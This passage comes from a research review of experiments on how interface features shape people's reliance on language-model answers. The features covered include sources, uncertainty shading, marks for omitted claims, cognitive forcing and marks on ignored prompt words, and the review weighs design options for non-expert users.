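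Sources did better because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The combined effect was statistically significant, unlike the smaller improvements in discrimination in many of these experiments. But the test conditions were favorable to sources, because the links were real and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of discovering the mistake. In ordinary use, a system may give a wrong answer because its source is wrong, and checking the source would then reinforce the error.

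Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened one for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta gave an explanation as well as sources, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 68.2% back to 76.9%. People may have felt no need to check an answer that came with a fluent explanation and links.

In an earlier part of the research, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions while talking through their decisions. In 11 cases, they reached the right answer even though ChatGPT's was wrong, and in seven of these they had checked its sources. This small study also suggests that sources help when people look at them.

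Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a different kind of clue, a self-contradiction. None of the explanations for right answers did. One of the three included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at roughly half.

In this set of answers, contradictions like this appeared only in wrong ones, and people could recognise their importance without already knowing the answer. A mark on an ignored word would need both properties. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Some of that gap could come from the three questions themselves, because the contradictions arose by accident and were not randomly assigned. The 69.7% is more worrying than the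 gap, because the evidence against those answers was in the same paragraph.

### Uncertainty for the whole answer, its arguments or its words

A system can also show how unsure it is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 people. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. Participants could open links in the model's answers or search the web before deciding.

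One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each. A third saw uncertain words shaded red, with darker red for more uncertainty. The remaining group saw only the answers.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
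| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% |

The shaded words look most like the display in the 2018 proposal, although they mark the system's answer instead of the user's question. They were meant as warnings, but they made people more likely to agree with the model. Agreement rose from 67.4% to 73.0% overall, and by about six percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, so people did not become noticeably better at choosing which answers to accept.

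Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about the details. If a few words are red, the rest may look safe. Marks on ignored words could have the same effect. A user who sees a line through "please" might conclude that the system properly accounted for every other word, including "not".

The shading was also a poor guide to which facts were doubtful. It showed how likely the model had been to produce each word, and a word can have a low probability simply because the sentence could be phrased well in several ways. Some participants said the shading showed them where to look, while others called it "visual noise".

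The diagram of arguments did not change how often people agreed with the model, but it led them to check less. They clicked links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% when the answer came without uncertainty figures, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. This didn't measurably harm their decisions, and the people who checked more were not noticeably more accurate. The questions were hard enough that many people could search the web and still get them wrong.

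Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The researchers deliberately used uncertainty estimates of the kind that current models produce, including overconfident ones, so this result does not show that uncertainty figures are useless. More accurate estimates might help people more. The experiment does show that people change their behaviour in response to marks even when the marks are not good enough to improve their decisions.

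### Marking what an answer leaves out

Two other experiments showed users what an answer had omitted, which makes them closer in purpose to the 2018 proposal. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers. It splits the papers and the model's answer into claims and matches them. Relevant claims appear on teal cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it omits them. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

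The researchers tested it on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each did two writing tasks about four papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary display that linked sentences in the answers to passages in the papers. Each task began with a draft of about 300 words from a language model, which participants could edit as they saw fit. The measure of reliance was how much of the draft survived:

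reliance = 1 − D / L

D is the number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text, and L is the number of words in the longer of the two. Neither count includes very common words such as "the". A participant who changed nothing would score 1.

PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, a fall of a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.44). But participants kept about three-quarters of the model's text whether or not they used PaperTrail. Reliance was 0.75 with it and 0.73 without it, a difference well within chance.

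Time was part of the reason. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes, and the system was slow to respond. One wrote that because time was short, they depended on the AI more and spent less time checking. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary display. People with a real deadline may well behave the same way, but those with more time or a better version of the tool might act on their doubts.

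A more basic problem with the measure of reliance is that it treats all edits alike. Someone who replaces the one false claim in a draft will score close to 1, while someone who rewords ten true sentences will score much lower. Nobody judged whether the final texts were more accurate, so participants with PaperTrail could have made better edits without making more of them. Scores also varied widely between people, and a study of 26 could easily miss a moderate change. The result therefore shows that lower trust did not lead to much more editing, but it may still have affected the quality of people's decisions.

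Łajewska and Balog had more encouraging results. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question. One answer was based on good sources, while the other was not or covered only part of the topic. Workers said which answer they trusted more, before and after seeing an explanation. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing explanations and in 165 after.

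The explanations made the weaker answer fairly easy to identify. Some included the statement that it "has no traceable origin", and all of them were accurate. A real system would have to detect its own weak answers before it could label them. Participants also saw a better answer beside the weaker one, whereas chatbot users normally see only one answer. Six of the 21 workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

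One kind of explanation, similar to a mark on an ignored word, was a warning that an answer covered only one aspect of the topic, with an example of something it might have missed. The warning moved people from the weaker answer to the better one in 19 of 100 comparisons, compared with 23 for a list of supporting passages and 27 for links between individual statements and passages. These differences are small, and the questions also differed. Łajewska and Balog tested the warning with more questions of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best, where people may care less about a missing aspect.

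The researchers also concluded that sources raised trust only for factual or technical questions, and that people largely ignored them for subjective ones. One worker wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". The conclusion is plausible, but it is based on the workers' comments. The researchers did not give people the same sources for comparable sets of factual and subjective questions, so we can't tell from this experiment how large the difference is.

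### Why trust and reliance diverge

Lee and See held that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. In these experiments the link was often weaker than that suggests, and sometimes the trust people reported moved in the opposite direction from their reliance.

| Change to the display | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Sources added to wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) | Rated the justification better, from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7 | Accepted fewer, from 78% to 68% |
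| Omitted claims marked (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Trusted the model less, from 4.2 to 3.7 out of 7 | Edited its text about as much as before |
| Uncertain words shaded (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Had about the same confidence in the model's answers | Accepted more, from 67% to 73% |
| Uncertainty shown for each argument (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Had about the same confidence in the model's answers | Clicked links less, from 56% to 32% of questions |

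Not all of these ratings measure trust, but researchers often use measures like them to decide whether a display has helped. Anyone who looked only at the middle column would have misjudged all four.

One reason for the mismatch is that a rating and a decision can be about different things. Do and colleagues showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about films starring Beyoncé that was about half wrong. When colours showed which phrases agreed with a reliable source, people gave the system that wrote the answer a higher trust rating than they had without colours, even though the answer was the same and the colours made its mistakes easier to see.

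People may have been giving the system credit for the display, or for seeming honest about its mistakes. They always saw the plain version first, so the order could also explain some of the rise. Even if the colours did raise trust, people would not necessarily have accepted the false statements. Someone can reasonably trust a system more because it marks its errors and still reject the marked parts. The study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether people would have rejected them.

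Acting on a doubt also takes more effort than reporting one. A participant can lower a trust rating with one click, but to correct a scientific summary they have to find the mistake, read the source and rewrite the sentence. Someone who has no better answer may accept the system's answer while distrusting it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that people rarely find out whether their edits improved a text. Without that feedback, people can't easily learn which doubts are worth acting on.

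The results also suggest that PaperTrail weakened the link between how much participants trusted the model and how much of its text they kept. The correlation was 0.57 with the ordinary display and 0.06 with PaperTrail. But 26 people are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The approximate 95% ranges are 0.23 to 0.78 for the ordinary display and −0.34 to 0.44 for PaperTrail. These overlap, so the apparent weakening could be partly chance.

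People also tend to give higher ratings to explanations that feel satisfying. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people said in 83% of cases that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces. Another model had written the one-sided explanations after the answer, so they couldn't be a record of how R1 reached it. People also judged answers no more accurately with one-sided explanations (58.3% correct) than with traces (60.4%). A company that chose between the two by asking users which was more helpful would choose the one-sided explanation.

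Overall reliance can be as misleading as a rating. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when sources were shown. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so acceptance averaged over right and wrong answers was 72.7% with nothing added and 70.8% with sources. The unchanged average in the PaperTrail experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason.

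### What reviews of many studies have found

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and concluded that ratings of trust are no substitute for such measurements. The studies tested explanations and other aids. Seven reported an improvement in appropriate reliance, five reported harm and six found no clear effect. These counts show that the results disagree, but they can't be used to estimate the average effect because they give a tiny study the same weight as a large one.

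The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) averages the results of experiments on explainable AI (XAI) with 4,589 participants in total. People given an AI system's output with an explanation performed better on average than people with no AI help. But they did only slightly better than people given the output alone, so most of the benefit came from the output. Haag reached a similar conclusion for classification tasks in an earlier paper, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024).

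This agrees fairly well with the experiments on language models. In Palod and colleagues' study, explanations raised the share of correct judgements by two to seven percentage points, and in Kim and colleagues' study, an explanation without sources raised it by three. A small average gain also fits the finding that explanations make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, because the extra wrong answers they accept partly offset the extra right ones.

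The true average may be smaller still, because Haag found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias from weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported them. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself. That doesn't prove that all types are equally good, but it is a reason to be sceptical when one type does best in a single small experiment, as two-sided arguments did in Palod and colleagues' study.

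The average also combines right and wrong answers, so it cannot show whether explanations increased overreliance. They probably did in some recent experiments. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI system's predictions when a language model explained them. Much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions, and people's overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. These results are less favourable than those of Kim, Palod and their colleagues, in whose experiments most of the extra acceptances were of right answers. One difference is that some of the explanations in the 2026 paper were deliberately persuasive.

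*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Participants got 37.0% of questions right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. They became more confident along the way, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. They knew the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them could have done better by accepting its answers. The explanation did not help them realise this or identify which answers to reject.

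## Design choices for people who are not experts

Sources improved people's decisions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, probably because people could open them to check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations in general help someone make a decision only to the extent that they let that person verify the system's answer. This standard is hard for marks on ignored words to meet, because knowing that a system ignored a word does not tell anyone the right answer.

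### What a user can verify

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. If a system answers that a maze has a way out, people have to solve the maze themselves to check the answer. But if the system also highlights a path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a film review are less useful, because people still have to read the rest of the review to know whether the system was right.

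Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They looked for complementary performance, where a person and a system together do better than either alone. They found it in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three cases, people also achieved it with just the system's recommendation and confidence.

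The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes, Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia game, is also doubtful because the computer's own accuracy is unknown.

Highlights can still help by exposing what Fok and Weld call a fatal flaw. For example, a doctor should worry if a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. Marking "not" as ignored in "hotels that do not allow dogs" would expose a similar flaw. Users could recognise it without knowing anything about the hotels, because they wrote the question and know best whether "not" mattered. This is the best argument for the 2018 proposal, since most other displays require users to judge facts they don't know or a system they don't understand.

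Marking ignored words lets users check only how the system read the question. A mark on "not" is a good reason to doubt the answer, but an answer can still be wrong when nothing is marked, because a system can use every word and get a fact wrong.

Fok and Weld also explain why exposing flaws often fails to help. Systems make many mistakes for plausible reasons, so the user sees no flaw. In other cases, as with the bricks, the flaw is real but the answer is right, and the user may reject the answer. A user who avoids that mistake still has to work out the answer from scratch, so the explanation saves them no time.

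For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. A valid proof is useful even if the system found the answer some other way. This reasoning does not apply to ignored words. Marking the word "not" as ignored is only a claim about what the system did, so it is worthless if false, and the user can't check it by rereading the question.

### When a mark is informative

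Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 90 are right (all figures here are invented). The display marks an ignored word on 6 of the 10 wrong answers (60%) and 27 of the 90 right ones (30%). Of the 33 marked answers, 27 are right, or about 82%, compared with 63 of the 67 unmarked answers, or about 94%.

Now suppose the marks appear on 30% of the wrong answers as well. Then 30 answers are marked, of which 27 are right, and 70 are unmarked, of which 63 are right. In both groups 90% of the answers are right, so the mark doesn't help the user decide whether to trust an answer.

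The table adds two systems with different accuracy.

| Answers that are right | Right answers with a mark | Wrong answers with a mark | Chance that a marked answer is right | Chance that an unmarked answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 82% | 94% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 30% | 60% | 43% | 72% |
| 99% | 30% | 60% | 98% | 99% |

When a system is right 60% of the time, a marked answer is more likely to be wrong than right, but at 99% accuracy nearly all the same marks are false alarms. A display that suited the photograph system of 2018 could therefore be a nuisance on a much more accurate one.

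It is less obvious what a user should do with a marked answer, since it still has an 82% chance of being right. Rejecting all 33 marked answers would avoid 6 mistakes but lose 27 right answers. Fok and Weld suggest that people should rely on themselves or the system, whichever is more likely to be right. By that standard, a user should accept a marked answer unless another method would give them the right answer more than 82% of the time.

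Many users can also look answers up, and the marks would help them decide which ones to check. Checking the 33 marked answers would find 6 of the 10 mistakes, while checking 33 answers at random would find about 3.

### Marking used words, ignored words or both

Marking the words the system used lets users see what the answer was based on, and attribution methods already produce scores for these words. But users then have to find the ignored words themselves, and they may overlook them.

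In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested how much it helps to point out an AI's mistake directly. Participants had to find which of four exits a large maze led to, using suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall. Some participants saw the whole path in one colour and had to find the mistake themselves. For others, the path either stopped at the wall or turned blue after crossing it.

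Nobody who saw the blue paths accepted a wrong answer, and this group overrelied less than either of the other two. But it had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong answers, and the researchers compared them partly with participants from their earlier studies. Blue also appeared only on wrong answers, so people could safely reject any answer that contained it. The result supports marking problems explicitly, but marks on ignored words would be less reliable signs of an error because they would also appear on right answers.

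Users might also misunderstand a mark on an ignored word. Dong and colleagues' tool, PromptExp, shades each part of a prompt according to its influence on the output. Ten software developers tried it for 20 minutes, and one task was to shorten prompts. One prompt asked for a Python function and included an instruction not to use augmented assignment, a shorthand such as "x += 1". A participant deleted the instruction because it had a low influence score.

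That was a sensible way to shorten the prompt, but the low score could also have meant that the model was ignoring an instruction it should have followed. A grey word can mean either that the system missed it or that the user didn't need to type it, and these call for opposite responses.

For someone deciding whether to accept an answer, it seems better to mark only the ignored words and explain what the mark means. Marking the used words too would give users the most information. As with two-sided explanations, showing reasons for doubt beside reasons for confidence might also make people less ready to accept the answer. But almost every word would then be marked, and the important ones would be harder to find.

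### Marking every low score or only important words

When a display marks every word with a low score, users can decide which of those words matter, and they are best placed to do so. Selecting the words automatically adds another judgement that could be wrong. If the selection leaves out an ignored word that mattered, users will think the system ignored nothing important.

Marking every ignored word would probably make explanations of long prompts hard to read. A similar problem appeared with PromptExp, which marks influential words. Dong and colleagues' participants gave its explanations an average of 4.2 out of 5 for being reasonable and accurate, but only 3.5 for a 33-word prompt. One participant commented that the results could be hard to interpret when a prompt had many tokens.

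Selecting which ignored words to mark could also make each mark more informative. In the earlier example, the system is right 90% of the time. Suppose that removing marks from words like "please" leaves marks on 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, which are also invented figures. Out of 100 answers, 14 would then be marked, 9 right and 5 wrong, so a marked answer would have a 64% chance of being right, down from 82%. One fewer mistake would be marked than before, but the user would have 14 answers to check instead of 33.

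Users could choose which words to test. One of the developers who tried PromptExp wanted it to focus on "specific tokens defined by the user". Someone looking for a hotel could tap "not" and find out whether the answer would have been the same without it. This would take one extra run of the system, or a few if its answers vary, instead of one for every word. It would also use the user's knowledge of what matters. But people have to suspect a problem before they look for it, so this option suits questions important enough to justify the effort.

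### Showing marks always, on request or only when a test fails

Users don't have to do anything to see marks that are always on, but producing the marks takes time. In Dong and colleagues' tests of PromptExp with Llama-2, a 50-token prompt took about 7 seconds with an explanation and 4.7 without one, even though the tool processed many altered prompts together. PromptExp therefore lets users switch explanations off.

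Showing the marks only on request avoids this delay for people who don't ask for them, and having to ask might also make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements so that people reason more carefully. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

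Two ordinary displays showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing displays made people click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
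| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing displays substantially reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with ordinary displays and 67% with forcing displays. Forcing displays therefore seem to have made people more cautious about good suggestions as well as bad ones. They would be most useful where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

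The three forcing displays did not differ significantly from one another, so a button may work as well as a 30-second wait. But the button in Buçinca and colleagues' study revealed both the suggestion and the explanation. A button that revealed only marks under an answer already on the screen would be easier to skip, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right, and overrely on the AI when checking isn't worth it. Their other maze experiments support this. A highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, but not in the smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which are tedious to follow, didn't reduce it in mazes of any size. People also overrelied less when a correct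 answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The maze results are fairly encouraging for marks on ignored words, because a mark takes little effort to read and the user may have no easy way to find the answer alone. But a mark only gives people a reason to doubt the answer, unlike a path through a maze, which lets them confirm the right exit. Vasconcelos and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to highlights on influential words, which give an incomplete account of what a model did.

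Extra effort also has drawbacks that differ between people. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked and trusted a display more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so choosing by user preference would have led to the wrong design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can raise mental effort and reduce performance.

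Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others, at least on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient alone.

The system could interrupt people less often by testing important words in the background and showing a mark only if the answer stayed the same without one of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly calls for friction at critical decision points.

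An occasional warning may not be enough by itself. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary displays showed the AI's confidence only when it was low, and people did no better with it than with the plain explanation. An unmarked answer would also be ambiguous, because it could have passed the test or never been tested. A short note such as "tested: not, dogs" would make the difference clear. None of these options is proven, but marking a few tested words automatically and the rest on request would require the least effort from users.

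### Showing a score or restating the question

A score can give more detail than a sentence, but people have to learn what it means. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a much more ambitious display for people with no background in AI research. It is a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Each cell shows the token closest to the model's internal state at that point.

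Users can also test whether the model uses the information in a cell. They enter two similar prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which city has the Eiffel Tower and another about which has the Colosseum, and drag a cell from the first prompt's grid onto the second's. If the second answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the information in that cell was enough to change the answer. This test distinguishes what the model uses from what it only represents, which a reasoning trace can't reliably do.

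The design followed a workshop with 13 philosophy students, many of whom struggled to read researchers' usual charts. Lincroft and colleagues responded by showing tokens instead of numbers, starting with guided examples known to work, and explaining beside each result what it does and does not establish. An ignored-word display could easily adopt that last idea by explaining the mark beside it instead of on a help page.

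They then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models are built. After excluding some participants, they analysed data from 32 people who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions correct, out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
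| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The differences in knowledge and self-rated understanding could be due to chance, but the evidence for lower mental demand is stronger. PatchLens encouraged people to experiment, but its users rated their understanding above their test scores on six of nine topics, compared with one for the other group. One of the largest gaps was on the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust an answer.

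The study measured knowledge and self-rated understanding, but participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so it can't show whether seeing inside a model helps people make that decision. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether teaching people about models helps. In a study by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson didn't stop people from accepting incorrect recommendations, and it made them ignore more correct ones. In another, by Clerc and colleagues, a two-hour workshop improved students' judgement of answers.

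PatchLens users also reported more trouble with the controls, while the other group complained more about jargon. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people have to learn how to use a display meant to reveal a mechanism. Learning it may be acceptable in an hour-long lesson, but someone looking for a hotel won't want to study a grid first.

Restating the question avoids this problem. But users may not notice when the restatement leaves out a detail (omission neglect), and a language model's restatement may not match the reading that produced its answer. It would be safer to add a test result in plain words, such as "The answer is the same without 'not'". That sentence describes the test without making claims about the system's inner workings, and it needs no colour scale.

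### Letting users act on a mark

A user who sees that the system ignored "not" still needs a list of suitable hotels. A button that repeats the request with that word enforced, like Google's "Must include" link, would save them from starting over. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort suggests that people would be more likely to act on a doubt if it took one click.

Enforcing a word is harder with a language model than with a search engine. A search engine can exclude every page that lacks the word, but a language model can only receive a stronger instruction, such as "make sure your answer takes account of 'not'". This might help, since the largest reasoning model in Shi and colleagues' experiment almost fully recovered when a user asked it to check the image again. But that experiment involved swapped images rather than ignored words. A model might also change a right answer because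 the request implies that it made a mistake.

The system should therefore show the new answer alongside the old one so that the user can compare them. It could also repeat the deletion test to see whether the new answer depends on "not". Otherwise, users may assume that the second answer is right because they asked for a correction.

The interface could also show what the system answers when "not" is removed. One of the developers who tried PromptExp asked to see the results of altered prompts to get ideas for improving the prompt. An ordinary user could use the altered answer to check whether the word was marked correctly. If the system lists the same hotels with and without "not", the user has evidence that it ignored the word and doesn't have to rely on the colour alone.

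Two identical answers would need an explanation, however, because an unchanged answer in a deletion test is the result that should concern the user. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a researcher learns something when an experiment on a model changes nothing, but a beginner may think the tool is broken.

### Fixing ignored words before users see them

If a system can detect that it ignored an important word, it could try again before showing an answer. Developers can find patterns in the mistakes more easily than users can. Fok and Weld think explanations may be more useful for finding faults in models than for helping people with individual decisions.

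Ten developers used PromptExp to examine sentences that a model had misclassified. For example, the model had labelled "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it" as positive. The display suggested that the model had given too much weight to "fun movie", and seven of the ten developers agreed that this helped them understand the error. Developers found the explanation helpful in 27 of 40 such judgements. But they already knew that the model was wrong, so the study did not test whether the display would have helped them spot a mistake.

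An automatic retry can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In the first invented example, the display marked 27 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Retrying all 33 would bring no net gain if it corrected three of the wrong answers but spoiled three of the right ones. Developers would have to measure both effects before using retries, but they can do that on test questions without asking users to find the mistakes.

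If someone types a famous riddle with "four" fish instead of three, only they know whether "four" was a mistake. Marking the word after the answer would help, but it would be simpler to ask beforehand, "The usual riddle has three fish. Did you mean four?" The user can answer that without understanding attribution or knowing the solution. When the meaning is clear, as with "not" in a hotel request, it makes more sense for developers to fix the system than to make every user watch for ignored words.
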